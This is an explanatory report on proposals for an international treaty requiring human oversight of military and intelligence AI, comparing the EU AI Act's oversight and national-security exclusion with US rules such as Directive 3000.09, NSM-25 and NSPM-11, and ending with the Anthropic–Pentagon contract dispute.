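# An international treaty on human oversight of military and intelligence AI: proposals, EU and US models, and obstacles

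## What would the treaty do, and what is human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct or stop an AI system, or review what it has done. Some lawyers and campaigners want international law to require states to provide such oversight, and some want the requirement to cover armed forces and intelligence services. Both already use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and sifting large volumes of data. No treaty yet requires states to keep people in charge of these uses. Advocates mostly cite domestic models, namely the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI products and their users, and a changing set of US presidential orders and Defense Department policies.

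*The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a short post on the *Michigan Journal of International Law* website, calls for a treaty based on the EU and US models. Published soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, it considers which AI needs oversight, when, by whom, and how far the oversight should go.

The treaty would cover AI used in employment, education and law enforcement (together with criminal justice). These three areas appear both in the draft AI Act's list of high-risk sectors and among the "sensitive domains" in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022. Healthcare is prominent in the US documents but would not be covered. The post acknowledges that the EU texts don't make clear when oversight should take place, and that the Biden order asked only for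 oversight of certain healthcare systems after they reach the market. It proposes oversight throughout a system's operation as the safe course.

As for who oversees, the post names no particular office or profession. It asks for trained people, and in particular for people trained to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Here the treaty would copy Article 14(4) of the draft AI Act, which listed five things an overseer must be able to do:

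- understand the system's capacities and limits fully, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

How far the oversight goes would depend on the sector and the context, with more testing and stricter governance wherever people can supervise less.

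These answers do not mention armed forces or intelligence services, because the proposed treaty is built from the overlap between two lists of civilian uses. The omission is still a little odd, since the post's evidence of American commitment to oversight includes the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is part of the Defense Department. The texts the proposal draws on have also changed. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with a reworded Article 14 and an exclusion for exclusively military, defence and national security uses. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and in June 2026 a new memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced the main US policy on AI in national security.

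In March 2024, while the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was finishing a treaty on AI, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) argued against exempting security agencies from it in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told delegates that a national security exclusion could leave countries more exposed to foreign adversaries and become an excuse for mass surveillance at home. More than a hundred European civil society groups asked the negotiators to drop the blanket exceptions for national security and for technology companies.

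### A proposal that does cover weapons

*Reconciling Automated Weapon Systems with Algorithmic Accountability* (Alexander, 2023), published on the *Harvard International Law Journal*'s website in October 2023, proposes a different scheme, with two tiers of rules for autonomous weapon systems. These are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tier I is a non-binding declaration. It would permit machine learning in weapons on condition that their use respects civilian life, and it would specify which breaches make a state responsible. Tier II is binding, and states could adopt it alone, in pairs or in larger groups. They would have to carry out impact assessments at several stages of a weapon's life and record the decisions made in its development. A joint commission would inspect each state's systems, and violations would bring sanctions.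 The inspections are modeled on those of New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia had suspended its participation in that treaty about eight months before the article appeared.

This adds a way of checking on states, which the Michigan post lacks. The supporting evidence is weaker than the design, because Alexander's examples of unreliable algorithms are all civilian. An American health algorithm recommended extra care for 17.7% of Black patients, when removing its bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%. Face recognition software had an error rate of 0.8% for white men and 35% for women of colour. These cases show that learned systems can fail badly for one group while working well for another, but not how often a weapon would hit the wrong target.

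Alexander also argues that nobody could be liable for a machine's error, since international criminal law requires intent and knowledge. That argument applies at most to the criminal liability of individuals. A state can be responsible for a breach that nobody intended, and Tier I itself relies on state responsibility.

A larger gap is that the two tiers don't specify who must approve a strike or be able to stop one. The Michigan post sets out detailed duties for the person overseeing the system but leaves out the military, while Alexander regulates military weapons but has little on that person's duties. Neither covers intelligence services.

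### Treaties and political declarations

Alexander's tiers depend on the difference between a treaty and a declaration. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever it is called. The parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. Many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, or formally confirms its consent, but a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state that doesn't join has no obligations under the treaty unless it agrees to them or the same rule becomes binding as custom. States may also join with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for them, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Hickok and Shattuck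 suggested something similar when they wrote that the United States could accept a comprehensive AI treaty and take a derogation, or opt-out, at ratification. An opt-out for military and intelligence AI would be very hard to reconcile with the purpose of a treaty that covered only military and intelligence AI.

A political declaration records what states say they will do but does not legally oblige them to do it. One example is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 32 states had endorsed by 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), two US defence officials, one of whom helped to develop the declaration, state in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that it neither alters existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. It is not always so clear whether a text is binding.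 The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law, is drafting guidance on the question, and Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reports the current thinking of its drafting committee. In its view, a text is binding if the participants intended to be bound. Calling the text a memorandum of understanding does not settle that, and even an express statement that it is non-binding is only "normally sufficient", since other clauses may contradict it. Non-binding texts can still have legal consequences, for instance when lawyers use them as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

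### What armed forces and intelligence services use AI for

Autonomous weapons are the best-known military use of AI, but only a small part of it. *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also lists decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Steene and Jenks add payroll, recruitment and promotion, as well as combining data from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A treaty on "military AI" that didn't define the term further would therefore also cover software that helps decide officers' promotions.

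Oversight matters most for weapons and decision-support systems. A decision-support system recommends targets, suspects or courses of action to a person who formally decides. In a targeting cell, it might combine drone video with phone data and propose a building to strike. In an intelligence agency, similar software might rank thousands of phone numbers by their links to a known suspect. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to the group's earlier research on Israel's use in Gaza of automated digital tools, some of which use AI.

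Autonomous weapons need not involve AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines among them, because a mine goes off when something triggers its sensor, without a person choosing the victim. This category is wider than Alexander's, which is defined by machine learning. The ICRC says that, apart from mines, militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. It is more concerned about the trend towards swarms, AI in targeting and a broader range of targets.

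### The law of war

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already governs these weapons, whether or not they use AI. All 196 states have ratified its core treaties, the Geneva Conventions, and 174 have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the rules of war explains that the law binds every party to a conflict, including non-state armed groups. Under the principle of distinction, fighters may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. States must also review the legality of any new weapon they develop or acquire, a process known as a weapons review.

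These rules call for judgements that depend on circumstances. For example, a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it is doing so. The ICRC's position is that people must make such judgements and remain accountable for them, even when machines carry out parts of the task. Apart from a few peacetime duties such as training, the law of war applies only in armed conflict. This limit matters for a treaty on intelligence because an agency that uses AI to watch its own citizens, or foreigners in a country at peace, falls outside that law. Any duty of oversight there has to come from human rights law, domestic law or a new agreement.

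### Operators, commanders and outside reviewers

People use "oversight" for at least three different things, and a treaty that did not separate them would be easy to satisfy on paper.

The most familiar kind of human oversight is an operator's control of a system while it runs. Examples include the five abilities in the draft Article 14(4) and a sailor's power to stop a ship's automatic gun before it fires.

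A commander's responsibility starts before the weapon is activated. Someone who launches an ordinary guided missile generally knows what it is meant to hit, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what will trigger it, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. That is feasible only within tight limits on targets, place and duration. An operator with a stop button may help, but cannot make that judgement for the commander. The US-led declaration also asks senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, though Steene and Jenks point out that this particular clause does not cover the use of those systems.

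Outside review means that a court, a parliamentary committee or an inspector with no part in the operation can examine it, usually afterwards. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, list this separately from control by users and state that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandates. Alexander's inspection commission would be an international form of outside review. The US-led declaration asks for much less, only that relevant defence personnel be able to audit how their own side built a system. Steene and Jenks add that it is not meant to let anyone outside the defence establishment do so.

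One form of oversight can exist without the others. An analyst may have full power to reject a computer's suggestions in a surveillance programme that no judge has examined, or a judge may have approved a programme in which nobody checks the individual results.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of operators' control uses the image of a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the image is appealing because it describes the relation between people and automated processes simply.

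With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision. A military example is a remotely piloted drone that fires only when its crew gives the command. In intelligence work, the equivalent would be requiring an analyst to confirm every name a system proposes before the agency adds it to a watch list.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Close-in weapons on warships work this way, detecting and shooting down incoming missiles while an operator can cancel the engagement. An intelligence agency might let software choose which intercepted messages to keep while a supervisor watches the selection and can stop it.

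When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. The oldest military example is a mine. An intelligence example would be a program that scored travellers and sent alerts to border posts without anyone checking the scores first.

The EU guidelines add the idea of a human in command, who decides whether and how to use a system. A general who forbids the use of an autonomous weapon in an inhabited town exercises this kind of control, and so does an agency head who refuses to run face recognition on protest footage.

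These labels describe where a person stands in the process more than what that person can do there. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem in a 2012 report, which classed weapons as "fully autonomous" if they had no human in the loop, or if they had a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Even a person in the loop may not exercise real control if automation bias leads them to approve whatever appears on the screen. The labels also don't match the legal categories. Under the ICRC's definition, a ship's close-in gun is an autonomous weapon even while an operator watches it, so a treaty that used this definition to regulate "autonomous weapons" would cover the gun, but one that banned only weapons with humans "out of the loop" would not. A clause requiring a human "on the loop" would also need to specify how much time, information and authority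 that person must have.

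## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists what the person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. This is more specific than the loop labels, which describe where the person stands in the process. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

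These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI that performs a safety function in products EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, when the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including face recognition at a distance, recruitment, education, policing and border control. A provider can avoid the high-risk label for an Annex III use if its system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified registration for such systems. Providers must still document their reasoning, and regulators can ask to see it.

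### Designing a system for oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context.

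A provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of software that helps officials decide visa applications might build in a display of the facts behind each recommendation and a button for rejecting it. It might also specify a rule for the immigration office to implement, such as requiring an official to read the whole file before refusing anyone. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on sale.

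The adopted Article 14(4) keeps the five abilities that the Michigan post proposed copying into a treaty, but weakens the requirement on understanding. The draft required overseers to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limits. The adopted text requires that they be able to "properly" understand the relevant ones and monitor the system well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This is more realistic because even developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs. The clause on automation bias singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, as decision-support systems do. The other three abilities are much as in the draft, and the stop button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

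The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it concerns what overseers are able to do, whether or not they ever do it. A provider would not breach Article 14 because an official accepted every recommendation for a year. The article also does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a system that acts by itself under supervision can comply.

Parts of this would be hard to apply to weapons. Most weapons exist to harm people or destroy things, so a duty to minimise risks to health would have to give way to the law of war's rules on whom an attack may harm. A missile in flight may also have no safe state to stop in, although steering it into the sea might sometimes count as one.

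### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 would achieve little if these people were untrained. Authority matters as much as training, because an official who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation cannot really override it. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they like, since Article 26 sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time for each decision.

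Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may create a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. They must immediately report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights law. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, though separate rules govern what the police must disclose.

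High-risk systems generate logs automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Providers have a similar duty for the logs they control, according to the list of provider obligations reproduced by Eduverse. Logs may let outside reviewers reconstruct what a system recommended and when. Six months would be a short minimum for military use, since investigators may not reach the site of a strike until long afterwards.

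Under the amended Article 99, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. An army or an intelligence agency has no turnover, so a treaty would need another kind of sanction.

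### Face recognition by the police

The Act's strictest oversight rules concern remote biometric identification, which identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. These rules also come closest to intelligence work.

Under Article 14(5), if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium acts on it. But the requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes much of the rule's value. The exception still needs a basis in law, so a police chief cannot simply waive the check.

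Article 26 adds outside review for searches of recorded footage. Police who use face recognition to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can apply beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match. They must record each use in the case file and report annually to regulators, leaving out sensitive operational data.

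Live identification in public places is subject to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. In the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, police may use it only for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

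Even then, they may only confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can begin without it and apply within 24 hours.

EU legislators therefore considered outside authorisation workable even in urgent counter-terrorism cases. The Act would not require an intelligence service using the same cameras for national security to get this authorisation.

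### When the rules start to apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start applying the high-risk rules in August 2026, with those for regulated products following a year later. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed both because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The timetable is now as follows:

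| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, including the limits on live face recognition by the police |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Without the last date, a system already on the market when the rules start would be exempt until its design changed significantly. One sale before the rules start is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A police force could therefore use an unchanged face recognition system without Article 14's safeguards until August 2030.

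The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 2(3) but loosened some related rules. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. The European Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to some regulated products where the safety law for those products gives equivalent protection.

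Because of the delay, there will be no record before December 2027 of how Article 14 works as a legal duty, so a treaty that copied it now would be using an untested text.

### The military and national security exclusion

The Act exempts most of the systems that a treaty on military and intelligence AI would cover. Under Article 2(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems insofar as a government body or private company sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

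Under Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the exclusion depends on the purpose of each sale or use. An ordinary civilian product is therefore outside the Act when an army uses it for a military purpose, even if the army has not changed it. The word "exclusively" might suggest that only purpose-built systems are exempt, and the European Commission's online summary gives this impression by describing the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for the excluded purposes.

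| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armies | No |
| An army uses a civilian product for a military purpose | Not to that use |
| A company sells the same face-search product to the police and an intelligence service | Yes to the company and the police, but not to the service's national security work |
| An army lends a surveillance system to the police, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

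The company that sells the face-search product has to comply with the Act because the police are among its customers. A detective who uses the product for a targeted search will need training and an authorisation, and the police force will have to keep the logs. An intelligence analyst who runs the same search for national security purposes has none of these duties under the Act, though national law may impose its own. If the analyst uses the product in an ordinary burglary investigation, the Act applies. Somebody therefore has to decide which purpose each search serves, and neither Article 2(3) nor recital 24 contains a procedure for doing so.

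### Why the EU leaves national security to its members

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, while the AI Act is mainly a law about the EU's internal market.

In recital 24, the legislators cited Article 4(2) to justify the whole exclusion, then gave further reasons for each part. For national security, they cited the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it. For military uses, they cited the EU's separate defence policy and public international law, which they called "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

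In their reasoning about military uses, the EU's legislators accepted that AI in warfare needs rules and placed those rules in international law, which helps the case for a treaty. They did not do the same for intelligence, which they left to national rules. The division of powers between the EU and its members limits what the EU can impose, but the members' governments can still agree to a treaty themselves.

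### The Court of Justice's limits on the exemption

The EU's Court of Justice interprets security exemptions narrowly. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) discusses the Court's 2020 ruling in La Quadrature du Net, a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain data on their customers' communications. The Court held that the national security exemption covers only what the state does without involving private companies. When a state imposes obligations on companies in an area that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

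The Court also defined national security as a state's overriding interest in protecting its core functions and the most basic interests of its society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Such threats differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of disturbances or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. A government therefore can't bring ordinary policing under national security by relabelling it. But the distinction is hard to apply because EU law defines public security in very similar terms. Vogiatzoglou adds that a developer cannot make it when building a system and putting it on the market.

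Article 2(3) is hard to reconcile with this ruling because it also exempts private contractors doing national security work. Vogiatzoglou argues that it conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks as primary law and so overrides ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. A challenge might still fail, because the 2020 case was about privacy and the Court could accept that legislators may give a different law a narrower scope. No case on the exclusion had reached the Court when the post appeared.

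Data protection law may fill part of the gap. According to the Verfassungsblog post, it still applies if a national security system uses personal data that private companies or the police originally collected. This claim seems to go further than the ruling, which depended more on the obligations a state imposes on companies than on where the state's data came from. Data protection law also has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do.

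### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Apart from the EU's limited powers, the main argument for the exclusion is secrecy. An intelligence service that followed Article 26 in full would have to register its systems, tell people that AI was helping to make decisions about them, and report serious incidents to a market regulator. Armed forces can also argue that they are already bound by the law of war, which suits their work better than a product safety law.

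Secrecy does not justify excluding intelligence services completely. The police also have secrets, and the Act protects them with narrower exceptions for sensitive operational data, while still requiring trained overseers and, for some face recognition, outside authorisation. Legislators could have designed similar rules for intelligence services. The division of powers between the EU and its member states better explains why they did not.

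Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also worry that governments will invoke national security to use intrusive AI in areas such as border management. Member states have no shared definition of national security, although the Court has tried to supply one. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, a phone-hacking program, as a bad precedent for using national security to avoid EU scrutiny. The scandal is evidence of how governments have used spyware, but not of how they will use the AI Act's exclusion, which they have had little reason to invoke while the high-risk rules do not apply.

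### How civil rules still reach defence

Armed forces and intelligence services buy technology from companies that also have civilian customers, so rules for the civilian market can affect them anyway. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) identifies three ways this might happen.

If rules on general-purpose AI lead companies to alter or withdraw a model, defence users lose access to the original even though their own use is exempt. Courts can also interpret civil laws in ways that affect defence. Cheverton thinks this is unlikely to matter in military operations, which the law of armed conflict governs, but could matter for contractual or criminal liability elsewhere. Limits on police AI could shrink the market for surveillance and pattern-detection tools, making them more expensive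 for defence buyers. A register that left out military systems might still list the commercial models they are built on, which could help an adversary.

The paper, sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, urges the defence community to join debates on civil regulation. It mostly forecasts problems for defence and does not measure them. Cheverton does favour some convergence, and recommends that defence bodies align their technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible and adopt civilian safety tools. One reason is that military and civil aircraft that use AI may have to share airspace.

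Vogiatzoglou expects that companies serving both markets will have to develop at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not require two versions, because a company can sell the compliant one in both markets. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a separate version for national security would be profitable. If it would not be, companies are more likely to make a single compliant product.

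An army or intelligence service that bought such a product would get the safeguards the Act requires of providers, including the override function, the instructions and the automatic logs. But the Act would not require the buyer to train the person at the screen, let that person reject a recommendation, or keep the logs. A large enough customer could also order a version without the safeguards, because the Act does not cover systems sold exclusively for military purposes. A treaty modelled on the Act would therefore have the most effect on these buyers if it included the deployers' duties in Article 26 as well as the five abilities in Article 14(4).

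## What do US rules require?

Unlike the EU, the United States has written rules specifically for AI in its armed forces and intelligence services. Most are executive-branch orders that a president or defense secretary can replace without a vote in Congress. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, and a presidential memorandum governs AI across national security, including intelligence.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

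The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that handles requests for review under the directive, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed but considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

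The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator sees a tank column on a drone feed and fires a missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself. If the operator sends a drone to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous.

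The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for AI, because the directive covers software inside a weapon system that identifies and ranks targets, but probably not a separate program that compiles a target list for a planning staff. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

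### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The central rule is that these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but other provisions partly clarify the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or request more operator input. Its controls must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system will each perform, and give trained operators a clear way to turn functions on and off.

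These rules do not require a person to approve each strike. The rule concerns what a weapon's design allows, and a commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the duration and the kinds of target. The directive also allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, with or without a supervising operator. The drone in the valley could comply even if it fired before anyone saw the tank, provided the department had approved it for that kind of mission.

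A flexible standard is defensible because a crew defending a ship may have seconds to stop a missile, whereas a strike on a car in a city allows more time and puts more civilians at risk. But the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and the directive sets no minimum. A treaty that borrowed the phrase without adding a minimum would leave each government to decide that for itself.

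### The senior review

The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through its approval process. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

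At the first review, the officials check that the weapon would allow appropriate human judgement, that its design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the department has planned realistic tests. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the department must have shown that the controls, training and doctrine work, tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and finished the legal review. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

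Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that engage only materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

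Most of the exempt weapons either intercept incoming missiles and drones or leave the choice of target to a person. An automatic gun that defended a base by firing at approaching soldiers would need the review, as would an exempt weapon if a commander wanted to use it outside the limits of its exemption.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The weapon must still allow human judgement, but it skips the procedure for checking that it does. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. Congress has taken some interest in them, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

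The review process is demanding, but all the reviewers work for the department, and the directive gives no role to a court or an independent inspector.

### Testing and training

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including analysis of behaviour the designers did not anticipate. The department must keep collecting data after the first operational tests and test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. For weapons that need senior review, it must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

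The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war. They must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The directive has no specific provision on automation bias, although the requirement to teach operators a system's limitations may partly address it.

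The directive requires the department to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly does not require the lowest possible level, since a weapon that never fired would be the safest. This is reasonable, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether a weapon meets the requirement.

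### The 2024 memorandum on national security AI

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it is of little use for a treaty on intelligence. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, was broader. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the three aims in the memorandum's full title: advancing US leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and making AI safe, secure and trustworthy.

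An accompanying framework contained the detailed rules. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses, required extra scrutiny for high-impact uses, and required agencies to follow minimum practices for managing risk.

Several of the prohibitions concerned intelligence work. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers that it was. Two others concerned military force. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight, and could not remove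 the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The high-impact list included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency could use AI for these purposes if it assessed the risks, tested and monitored the system, trained its staff and provided for human oversight. The framework therefore applied to intelligence analysts some of the safeguards that Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons operators. But it was an internal policy, and agencies could waive these minimum practices in some cases.

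### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and sets out a policy with four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
- **Adaptation:** agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
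- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. No company or adversary may have the ability to disable it, block its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

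Human oversight enters mainly through the third and fourth pillars. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That would fit a drone operator who can abort an attack, but it might also fit an agency that checks a watch-list program once a month and removes names the program added by mistake. The definition does not specify who must do the monitoring, how quickly they must act, or whether they must be able to act before the harm occurs.

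The memorandum assigns accountability through the chain of command, which it defines as the designated succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". If targeting software recommends the wrong building, the commander cannot shift responsibility to the software. This principle is useful for a treaty because it makes an identifiable person answerable for each use. But only superiors inside the government are certain to hold that person to account. The memorandum creates no outside reviewer, and its last clause rules out any right enforceable in court against the government.

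The ban on surveillance is also narrow. It covers only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", so an agency can add AI to any programme that it has authority to run and that its lawyers consider legal. The privacy protections refer to American citizens. EPIC objects that US privacy law and the Constitution also protect non-citizens in the United States. This pillar gives little protection to foreigners abroad, whom US intelligence agencies mainly exist to watch.

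### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clause about companies disabling AI followed a dispute over who may limit the government's use of a model. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. In his account, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and a legal battle followed.

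The company's limits were stricter than government policy. Directive 3000.09 allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass the review, so a weapon could meet the Pentagon's rules and still breach the contract. Large-scale surveillance can also be lawful, depending on what data an agency collects and how it gets them.

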